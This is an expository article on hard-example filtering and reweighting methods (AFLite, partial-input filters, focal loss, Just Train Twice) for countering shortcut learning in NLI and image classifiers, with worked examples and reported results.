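# Training on hard examples selected to defeat shortcuts, and why it can fail on easier inputs

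## Shortcuts, intended rules and the case for hard examples

Hard-example filtering is a way of choosing training data for machine-learning models. Researchers run one model over a dataset, remove the examples it predicts well, and train a new model on the rest. They do this to keep the new model from learning a *shortcut*, a shallow rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but not in general. They want it to learn the *intended rule*, which is correct on every input of interest. On many datasets the two rules give the same answer nearly all the time, so researchers can't tell which one a model has learned from a standard test drawn from the same source as the training data.

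Filtering has improved models in some experiments and made them worse in others. Some of the decline was on inputs that look easier than anything in the filtered training set. This is puzzling because a model that has learned the intended rule should get those right too.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate how a shortcut arises with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use position instead of the intended rule, shape. The same thing happens with real data. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise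 which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A good case to follow in detail is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). A common training set for it is MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut is "many shared words means entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied its strictest form, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Two of their pairs differ only in who paid whom:

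| | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing example | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | entailment | entailment |
| Conflicting example | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | not entailment | entailment |

The shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on an *agreeing example*, but only the intended rule gives the right answer on a *conflicting example*.

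Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. Because the loss depends only on the answers, two rules that give identical answers on every training example have the same loss, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay by three of the researchers behind the star-and-moon experiment, explains that position and shape are both valid solutions to the training problem, so there is no reason to expect the network to use shape rather than position. People expect it to use shape only because they classify by shape themselves.

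MNLI contains some training examples on which the overlap shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so answering "entailment" on all of them is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" paired with "I care"). A model can fit those pairs by adding a shortcut about negation while keeping the one about overlap. That leaves 128 contradicting pairs in a training set of 392,702.

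Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, got nearly the same count: 2,139 full-overlap pairs labelled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction. They also built a synthetic training set with no conflicting examples, in which every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this set, its accuracy on conflicting test pairs dropped towards zero.

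### The HANS test set

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to break the overlap shortcut. It covers three versions of the rule: the hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order, or repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit of it. For each version they wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut is right and five on which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The result is 30,000 pairs in two equal halves. In the entailment half every pair is an agreeing example. In the non-entailment half every pair is a conflicting one. (HANS has only these two labels; when a model answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the scoring counts either as non-entailment.)

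A model that follows the shortcut scores 100% on the entailment half of HANS, 0% on the non-entailment half and 50% overall, the same as random guessing, so the two halves have to be scored separately. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then state of the art. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right on the entailment half but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailment half.

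Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the BERT experiment in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, where it answered "entailment" for 94.7% of pairs, so it was right on roughly 97% of the entailment half and 7% of the non-entailment half. Larger models do better but still score lower on HANS than on MNLI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with no task-specific training.

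Crowd workers got 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs right, which suggests that the conflicting pairs are not simply harder sentences. The overlap shortcut was therefore not what made HANS difficult for them.

### Why the simpler rule often wins

Geirhos and colleagues list four things that determine which rule a model learns when several fit the data equally well, or nearly so: the model's architecture, its training data, the loss function and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the model step by step. Together these make some rules easier to learn than others. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position shortcut in the star-and-moon task. Standard optimisers tend to find simple functions, and the usual loss for classification changes a model little once it has a simple rule that works.

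*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and is shorter, where a rule's length is the number of bits needed to write it down. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will therefore pick a shortcut over the intended rule if one exists.

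In one of their examples, the task is to accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every binary string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. Memorising those two can take fewer bits than checking the general pattern, but the memorised list then rejects 000111.

Preferring short rules is normally sound. With *n* independent training samples, a rule of *k* bits that fits them all has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most

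(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

on new inputs from the same source. For 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule comes with a ceiling of about 0.7% and a 1,000-bit rule with one of about 7%. The shortcut thus carries a better guarantee than the intended rule, in-distribution. The formula is silent about out-of-distribution inputs, those from a different source, and it is there that the two rules may part.

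The difficulty persists with newer training methods. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. An unrestricted version could read all of its earlier working, while a restricted version could read only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on workings no longer than those in training. On workings 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the unrestricted version was 24.5% accurate and the restricted version 99.3%. One shortcut available to the unrestricted version was to copy a number still visible in its working that happened to equal the final answer in the training data.

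Older shortcuts also persist. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, then edited those patterns out of sentences to see whether a classifier's answers changed. The overlap shortcut turned up again, although no one had named it in advance. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) still treat shortcuts as a source of error in large language models. They prove that the best test-time correction for a shortcut depends on the training distribution, and that the trained model and unlabelled test inputs are generally not enough to determine that correction.

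Simplicity is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks in which the intended feature was simple and predicted the label perfectly, while the misleading feature predicted it only some of the time. Classifiers still relied on the misleading feature, because its correlation with the label produced two kinds of skew in the data, one geometric and one statistical. On easy tasks with neither skew, the linear classifiers they analysed ignored the misleading feature.

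BERT had the ability to do better on HANS. Earlier work had found that it handles grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the two ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). McCoy and colleagues concluded that much of the fault lay in the MNLI training data, which did too little to make the model use what it could already represent. If they are right, the remedy is to change that data.

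### The argument for filtering

The direct way to change the data is to write more conflicting examples, and McCoy and colleagues did raise HANS scores by adding HANS-like pairs to the training set. But somebody has to notice the shortcut first. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, object that such methods can only reach the biases that researchers manage to recognise and list. They propose letting a model find the suspect examples, with an algorithm called AFLite that repeatedly removes whatever simple classifiers predict most reliably. The model whose errors or low confidence decide what counts as hard is the *reference model*. Spelled out, the reasoning behind hard-example filtering runs like this:

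1. Most training examples are agreeing examples. Both rules answer them correctly, so they carry no information about which rule a model has learned, and training can do without them.
2. Conflicting examples do carry that information, because a model that follows the shortcut gets them wrong.
3. The examples that a reference model gets wrong, or rarely gets right, are mostly the conflicting ones.
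4. The shortcut cannot fit conflicting examples, so training on those alone leaves only the intended rule to learn.

A model trained on the hard examples should therefore also get the easy ones right, since the intended rule is correct on both. Premise 2 is true by definition. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, so experiments can overturn them.

Premise 3 has some support. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested how well labels could be guessed from word overlap alone. The guesses had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 57% on the unfiltered data, 54% on the normal version of the finished dataset and 40% on its hard version. Filtering had reduced the share of examples in which overlap reveals the label. But these scores reveal little about what else the hard version contains, because a wrong label or a missing piece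 of background knowledge will defeat a reference model just as misleading overlap will.

Premise 1 starts from the claim that examples where the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer cannot reveal which rule a model has learned. That is a matter of logic, but the premise then makes the much stronger claim that these examples contribute nothing to learning the intended rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a setting where the stronger claim looks doubtful. They trained tiny transformers to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even, in a setup where the models could instead use the shortcut of checking whether the largest integer is odd or even.

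When the shortcut and the true rule agreed on half the training examples, the shortcut was no better than chance, and a two-layer model learned the true rule in none of 30 runs. When they agreed on 90% of examples, it learned the rule in 23 of 30. The proposed explanation is that the model soon fits the agreeing examples by using the shortcut, after which those examples contribute almost nothing to the updates and the conflicting minority dominates them. The simplest one-layer model showed the opposite effect, learning the true rule in 10 of 30 runs at an even split and in none at 90%.

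The result is hard to apply to filtering. In a variant with three possible answers, training sets with fewer agreeing examples than chance worked as well as sets with more, so the benefit seems to come from lopsided data in general. Still, the result shows that deleting agreeing examples can't be assumed harmless.

As for premise 4, ruling out the shortcut leaves only the intended rule if no third rule fits the conflicting examples equally well. The selection procedure does not guarantee that there is no such rule.

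### Hard for which model, and easier in which sense

"Hard" always means hard for a particular reference model. Le Bras and colleagues score an example by how often classifiers trained on other parts of the dataset predict its label correctly. This score depends on the numerical features chosen to describe each input and the type of classifier trained on them, so changing either may change which examples count as hard.

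In one demonstration, the data were points in concentric circles, most of which had an added feature that gave away the label. After filtering removed many of the points with this feature, a linear classifier could no longer solve the task, but a non-linear one still could. An example that is hard in this sense isn't necessarily hard for another model or for a person.

"Easier" is looser still. When a model trained on hard examples does badly on easier out-of-distribution inputs, the inputs may be any of these:

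- **Agreeing examples**, on which the shortcut happens to give the right answer, such as the entailment half of HANS.
- **Ordinary inputs**, which nobody selected or wrote to make a model fail.
- **Problems of lower difficulty**, which take fewer steps or less knowledge. For language models the usual yardstick is the pass rate, the share of a model's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct.

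In practice, an example that agrees with the shortcut may not be ordinary or easy. The entailment half of HANS consists of agreeing examples, but they are template sentences and hardly ordinary. Crowd workers found them about as difficult as the conflicting half and harder than MNLI, where people from the same pool score 92%. A batch of ordinary sentence pairs will also contain a few conflicting examples, as MNLI does. A simple sum can have a high pass rate without any shortcut being involved.

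## How hard examples are selected

### Keeping what a limited model gets wrong

The simplest filter uses a reference model that is given too little of the input to follow the intended rule. For NLI, this is usually a classifier that is given only the hypothesis. Whether one sentence entails another depends on both, so a hypothesis-only classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, unless some hypotheses contain clues to their labels.

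Hypotheses alone often reveal their labels, as Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases, on hypotheses without their premises. Their main dataset was SNLI, a Stanford collection with about 550,000 training pairs based on image captions. The classifier labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always giving the most common label would score 34%. On MNLI it scored 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

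The crowd workers who built these datasets received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many contradicted a premise by negating it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" indicate contradiction. They often replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") to write an entailed hypothesis, and added a purpose or a cause to write a neutral one.

The filter takes three steps:

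1. Train the limited model on part of the data.
2. Have it label examples it did not train on.
3. Discard the examples it labels correctly and keep the rest.

Gururangan and colleagues applied this filter only to test sets, calling the discarded pairs Easy and the kept pairs Hard. They then tested three NLI models trained on unfiltered data. Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong were also harder for these full models. The best model got 93% of the Easy SNLI pairs right and 73% of the Hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 88% and 64%.

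He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, tried the same filter on training data, as a baseline for a gentler method. They removed every training pair that a limited classifier labelled correctly and trained BERT on what was left. With three different limited classifiers, BERT's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs came out very differently:

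| Limited classifier | What it sees | Its own accuracy on SNLI | BERT's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filtering) | – | – | 90.8% |
| Hypothesis only | the second sentence | 61.8% | 71.2% |
| Handmade features | shared and unshared words, negation, difference in length | 76.7% | 46.3% |
| Bag of words | the words of both sentences, without their order | 81.2% | 35.8% |

The loss of data explains little of this. If the bag-of-words classifier was about as accurate on the training pairs as on the test pairs, filtering left roughly 100,000 training pairs, and Le Bras et al. found that BERT still scores 87.6% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen SNLI pairs. The information available to the limited classifier matters more. He et al. note that the words of two sentences, even out of order, carry much of their meaning. A filter based on those words will therefore remove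 many pairs that involve no shortcut.

Step 2 uses examples the model did not train on because a partial-input model is likely to fit its own training set, with or without a shortcut, and almost every example would then count as easy. Reif and Schwartz (2023) describe this problem in *Fighting Bias with Bias*. They average the model's confidence in the correct label over all its passes through the data, including the early ones, and treat the examples with the lowest averages as hard. Another solution is cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

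A hypothesis-only filter also misses any shortcut that needs both sentences. To demonstrate this, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an artificial version of SNLI in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair determined the label. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, A with D neutral, and so on. No code word revealed the label by itself, so only a model given both sentences could use the code words, and it could get every answer that way.

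Real data contain milder cases. On ordinary SNLI, their hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so one more word was enough to solve about 15% of the pairs that the filter would have kept as hard. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". A person couldn't infer the answer from that noun, but in the training data, captions about children smiling at a camera came with contradicting hypotheses about crying.

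### Where AFLite came from

AFLite grew out of work on multiple-choice questions. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a dataset of questions about what happens next in a video, each with one true ending and three false ones produced by a language model. For each question they generated a pool of 1,023 false endings and kept a small working set. In every round they trained classifiers on a random 80% of the questions. In the other 20%, they replaced false endings that the classifiers had spotted with more convincing ones from the pool. The classifiers used stylistic features, such as length and common words, and over many rounds their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

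This procedure needs a large supply of replacement answers, which most datasets lack. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which deletes whole examples instead of replacing their answers. The WinoGrande questions ask which of two people or things fills a blank in a sentence. AFLite kept 12,282 of about 47,000 candidate questions. Le Bras and colleagues later worked out the theory behind the method and applied it to NLI and image classification.

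### AFLite step by step

The inputs are a labelled dataset and five settings: the number of random splits per round (*m*), the training set size for each split (*t*), the maximum number of examples to remove in one round (*k*), a score threshold (*τ*) and a minimum size for the final set (*n*). The output is a subset of the dataset.

1. **Warm-up.** Train a strong model on a small random part of the dataset, then set that part aside for good. For SNLI this was RoBERTa, a more capable successor to BERT, trained on 10% of the pairs.
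2. **Features.** Run the warm-up model over all the other examples and store the numbers in its last layer before the output. These features stay fixed from now on.
3. **Random splits.** Pick *t* examples at random, train a linear classifier on their features and labels, and use it to predict the labels of all the others. Do this *m* times.
4. **Scores.** Give each example a predictability score, the number of correct held-out predictions for it divided by the total number of held-out predictions for it.
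5. **Removal.** Among the examples that score at least *τ*, remove the *k* with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than *k*.
6. **Repetition.** Go back to step 3 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold, or when the set has shrunk to *n*.

The warm-up model and the linear classifiers together serve as the reference model. The main runs used these settings:

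| Dataset | Splits per round (*m*) | Training size (*t*) | Most removed per round (*k*) | Threshold (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 64 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.75 |
| SNLI | 64 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| MNLI | 64 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 64 | 32,700 | 33,600 | none; stops at 640,000 images |

AFLite reduced SNLI from about 495,000 pairs to 92,000. Removing 10,000 pairs per round takes about 40 rounds and more than 2,500 linear classifiers. This is practical because the features are already stored and linear classifiers train quickly, whereas the SWAG procedure had to retrain its full models in every round.

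### The objective behind it

Le Bras and colleagues present the algorithm as an approximation to an ideal filter. Let *D* be the dataset, Φ the fixed features and *M* the family of classifiers, here linear ones. For any subset *S* of *D*, they define *R*(Φ, *S*, *M*) as the best held-out accuracy that classifiers from *M* can reach on *S* using only the features. The ideal filter solves

minimise *R*(Φ, *S*, *M*) over all subsets *S* of *D* with at least *n* examples.

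To measure *R*, hold out a random part of *S*, train on the rest, record the accuracy on the held-out part, and average over all the ways of choosing that part. If the held-out parts all have the same size, the average can also be taken example by example:

*R* = (1/|*S*|) Σ *p*(*i*), summed over the examples *i* in *S*,

where *p*(*i*) is the probability that a classifier trained without example *i* predicts its label correctly. The predictability score in step 4 is an estimate of *p*(*i*) from *m* random splits.

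Solving the problem exactly would mean comparing every subset. A dataset of 100 examples has more than 10<sup>29</sup> subsets of 50 or more. AFLite instead removes the examples that contribute most to *R*, recomputes the scores and repeats. The result may not be the best subset, because removing one example changes the scores of others and AFLite doesn't look ahead to those changes. Le Bras and colleagues say that looking ahead could improve the selection, but they found that AFLite worked well without the extra computation.

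This objective does not include the intended rule. A linear classifier may predict a label because RoBERTa's features encode a shortcut or because they encode what the sentences mean, and the example gets a high score either way. For example, AFLite removed an SNLI pair with the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". Both the overlap shortcut and an understanding of the sentences lead to the correct label.

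The pairs that AFLite keeps are also mixed. One requires some knowledge of the world to see that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight, and a filter should keep pairs like this. Another describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its official label is neutral, but many readers would choose entailment.

### One round on ten examples

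Suppose there are ten sentence pairs and the only feature is whether their word overlap is high or low. The overlap shortcut, which predicts "entailment" for high overlap and "not entailment" for low overlap, is right on eight pairs and wrong on two.

Each split trains on four pairs, two with high overlap and two with low, and tests on the other six. To label a held-out pair, the classifier looks at the two training pairs with the same overlap. If they share a label it gives that label, and if they disagree it guesses. Let *k* = 2 and *τ* = 0.7. Averaged over all possible splits, the scores are:

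| Pairs | Overlap | Correct label | Shortcut | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | high | entailment | right | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | high | not entailment | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | low | not entailment | right | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | low | entailment | wrong | 0 | 0 |

When pair 1 is held out, the two high-overlap training pairs come from pairs 2, 3, 4 and 5, which allows six combinations. Three of them contain only entailment pairs, and the classifier is right. The other three include pair 5, and the classifier guesses, so it is right half the time. Pair 1's score is therefore (3 + 1.5)/6 = 0.75. When pair 5 is held out, all the high-overlap training pairs are entailments, so the prediction is always wrong.

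Eight pairs tie above the threshold, and AFLite ends the first round by removing two of them, say 4 and 9. In the second round, the high-overlap training pairs for pair 1 come from 2, 3 and 5. One of the three combinations gives the right answer and two lead to a guess, so pair 1 scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67. No pair now reaches 0.7, so the algorithm stops with eight pairs left. Average held-out accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%, the same as guessing.

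The shortcut still gives the right label for six of the eight remaining pairs. A classifier trained on four pairs often misses a pattern that holds three times out of four, but one trained on 50,000 would find it easily. On a large dataset with this one feature, AFLite would keep removing examples the shortcut gets right until the two labels were about equally common among high-overlap pairs.

### One pass or many

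If a fixed filter uses the shortcut itself as its reference model, it keeps only two of the same ten pairs, 5 and 10, because the shortcut gets the others right. In those two pairs, high overlap always goes with "not entailment", so a new classifier could get both labels right by reversing the old shortcut. The fixed filter can't detect this because its reference model isn't retrained on the remaining examples. AFLite trains new classifiers in every round, so if a reversed pattern became strong enough to predict held-out labels, the examples that follow it would get high scores and become candidates for removal.

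A fixed filter leaves the examples on which one rule fails, while AFLite is meant to leave a set in which no linear classifier can predict the labels well from the features, whichever label a pattern favors.

Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a one-pass version on SNLI. The one-pass version used a single model to remove the most predictable pairs all at once, and it left a set of the same size, 92,000 pairs. RoBERTa scored as follows:

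| Training data | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.6% |
| Random 92,000 pairs | 88.3% |
| 92,000 pairs left by one-pass filtering | 72.1% |
| 92,000 pairs left by AFLite | 62.6% |

AFLite filters the evaluation pairs as well as the training pairs, so a lower score here means that the filter left fewer regularities for RoBERTa to use. RoBERTa scored almost ten points lower with AFLite than with the one-pass version. But AFLite differs from that version in using both many rounds and many classifiers per round, and the result doesn't separate their effects. Out-of-distribution tests are needed to check whether RoBERTa has learned the intended rule, and AFLite did help on some of these tests.

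A more recent filter combines partial inputs with repeated rounds. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for questions about images and videos that a model can answer without seeing them. They train a language model on the text of four fifths of a test set, score it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every question has a score. On VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about indoor scenes on video, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 without access to the videos. One pattern the model could learn from the text is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. Comparing scores before and after training separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the dataset.

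Brown and colleagues then removed the most predictable questions in batches. Like AFLite, they rescored the remaining questions after each batch because every removal changes which ones are predictable. To check the result, they measured how much better a video model trained on similar questions scored with the video than without it. The difference was 12.4 points on the full benchmark and about the same after they removed 54% of the questions at random. It was 14 to 15 points after they removed 54% with a version of the automatic filter based on handmade features of the questions. With filters they wrote by hand after studying the answer statistics for each type of question, it was 16.7 points.

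### How the choice of reference model changes the selection

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI with features from three models of increasing strength. ESIM is an NLI model older than BERT.

| Source of features | Pairs left for training | BERT's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 550,000 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 138,000 | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
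| BERT | 109,000 | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

A stronger reference model leaves a smaller set that is harder for every model tested, and somewhat harder for people. If the reference model is weak, the remaining examples contain patterns that a better model can use, as happened with SWAG. The best models scored under 60% when SWAG appeared, but BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) traced much of BERT's success to the style of SWAG's machine-written endings, because BERT reached 75% from the endings alone.

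HellaSwag rebuilt the SWAG dataset with BERT as the reference model and a better language model to write the false endings. BERT then scored 47%, while people scored 96%. The better generator was essential. When BERT was used to filter endings from SWAG's original generator, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the filter could only choose from the endings it was given, and even the most convincing of those were easy to recognise.

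Which examples are predictable can also differ between reference models of similar strength. Brown and colleagues replaced their language model, Qwen2-7B, with LLaMA-3-8B and found that the two lists of the 1,000 most learnable questions shared only about 60% of their entries. They conclude that no single pruned set is the correct one.

Reif and Schwartz provide a way to compare methods of selecting hard examples. They reversed the usual filter by training a large RoBERTa model on the easy 79% of MNLI and testing it on hard examples from the evaluation set. They selected the hard examples in three ways: examples on which a model that sees both sentences had low average confidence, examples on which a hypothesis-only model had low average confidence, and examples whose label was in the minority within a group of similar examples.

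| How they chose the hard examples | Trained on all of MNLI | Trained on a random 79% | Trained on the easy 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, both sentences | 59.9% | 59.5% | 51.7% |
| Low confidence, hypothesis only | 79.7% | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Minority label among similar examples | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |

Removing the hard fifth of the data lowered performance by 8 to 21 points, while removing a random fifth barely lowered it. All three methods therefore find examples with information that the rest of the dataset largely lacks. The minority-label method, which doesn't use the model's confidence, had the largest effect.

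Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the widest comparison of reference models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter evaluation sets. The linear classifiers still train only on training examples, but in every round they also score the evaluation examples, and the algorithm removes all of those that reach the threshold. Phang and colleagues filtered SNLI, MNLI and two sets of commonsense questions with each of 18 reference models, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

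Stronger reference models again produced harder sets. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest reference model. The models' ranking also changed from one filtered set to the next. Part of this change is noise, because when every model scores close to chance, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. But filtering with a given model consistently lowered that model's own rank, usually by several places, and never raised it, so some of the selected examples are hard for the reference model in particular.

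Phang and colleagues also checked how far people agreed on the selected examples. Five crowd workers had labelled each evaluation pair in MNLI and SNLI, and a pair entered the dataset only if at least three of them chose the same label. Average agreement was 88.5% across the full MNLI set, 87.2% among the pairs left after filtering with the weakest reference model, and 73.2% among those left after filtering with the strongest. Agreement on the pairs removed in the first round was about 91% whichever model did the filtering. The low-agreement pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and it isn't possible to tell which from agreement alone.

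## Giving hard examples more weight instead of deleting easy ones

A filter gives each training example a weight of one or zero. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed methods that keep the whole dataset but change how much each example counts towards the loss. Some base an example's weight on the confidence of the model being trained, and others on a separate reference model.

### Weights from the model's own confidence

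Focal loss needs no reference model. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the ordinary loss is −log *p*. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as *p* grows:

FL(*p*) = −(1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup> log *p*

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2 the values are:

| Probability of the correct label | Ordinary loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
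| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 |

The loss on the first example is 22 times the loss on the last under the ordinary formula, and about 1,770 times under focal loss.

Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed focal loss for finding objects in photographs (*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017). Their detector evaluates about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them background. Its average precision was 36.0 with focal loss, compared with 32.8 for the best version of a method that trains on the highest-loss locations and discards the rest. Giving easy locations less weight therefore worked better than discarding them, but the paper was addressing an excess of easy background, not shortcuts.

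Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, tried the same loss on NLI. They trained BERT on MNLI five times for each value of γ, then tested it on MNLI, on the Hard MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and on HANS. The average accuracies were:

| γ | MNLI | Hard MNLI pairs | HANS, entailment half | HANS, non-entailment half | HANS overall |
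|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8% | 76.1% | 99.6% | 4.8% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 98.6% | 11.2% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 74.4% | 92.0% | 27.1% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 92.7% | 56.2% |

With focal loss up to γ = 5, BERT gained more on the conflicting half of HANS than it lost on the agreeing half. But it got worse on the Hard MNLI pairs, where giving hard examples more weight should have helped. Rajič and colleagues found that focal loss made BERT less certain of its answers without making it better at difficult pairs. At γ = 10, BERT answered "not entailment" to most HANS pairs, whether or not that was correct. This reversal barely changes MNLI accuracy because so few MNLI pairs have full word overlap.

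The improvement at γ = 5 also depends on when training ended. These runs used early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out data. Without it, BERT scored 64.8% on HANS with the ordinary loss and 65.2% with focal loss, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. So training longer helped more than any value of γ had. Adding 1,000 HANS pairs to the training data raised the score to 94.2% with the ordinary loss but only to 67.6% with γ = 5.

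### Weights from a smaller network

Focal loss reduces the weight of an example whether the model got it right through a shortcut or through the intended rule. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, tried to separate the two cases by training a very small network first, on the assumption that it could learn little except shortcuts. An example's weight for the larger network is then

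*w* = 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the small network's probability for the correct label. The weights in each training batch are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the small network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 in a batch of three. The weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, or 0.083, 0.083 and 0.833 after rescaling, so the third example counts ten times as much as either of the others.

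They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, treating each of the 45 pairs of classes as a separate task. In each class, they added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In another, it was a faint noise pattern. The small network had one four-channel convolutional layer, and the larger one was ResNet-56, a standard image classifier with 56 layers. They averaged the results of ten runs per task.

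After ordinary training, ResNet-56 did very well when the test images had the usual shortcut and badly when the shortcuts were swapped between classes. When it was trained on examples weighted by the small network, it was about equally accurate on images with the usual shortcut, the swapped shortcut and no shortcut. On images where the shortcut was absent or helpful, it was slightly less accurate than after ordinary training.

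Weights from a second ResNet-56 improved accuracy on swapped shortcuts by a smaller amount and lowered it on the other two test sets. Dagaev and colleagues also checked whether the weights alone revealed which training images had the pixel line. The small network's weights identified them with 92% accuracy. The large network's weights reached 70%, the same as labelling every image shortcut-free. A network that can learn the intended rule also classifies ordinary images correctly, so its confidence does little to show which images contain a shortcut.

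The setup suits the method, since one layer is enough to learn the shortcut and 70% of the training images don't have it. Even here, the benefit was smaller for pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network had learned some of the real differences.

### Extra weight for the first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model of the same type for both stages. They train the first model briefly, collect the set *E* of training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model from the start with the loss

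λ × (sum of losses in *E*) + (sum of losses outside *E*).

For example, if the first model gets 100 of 1,000 examples wrong and λ is 6, the errors count as 600 examples and the rest as 900, so the errors' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 40%.

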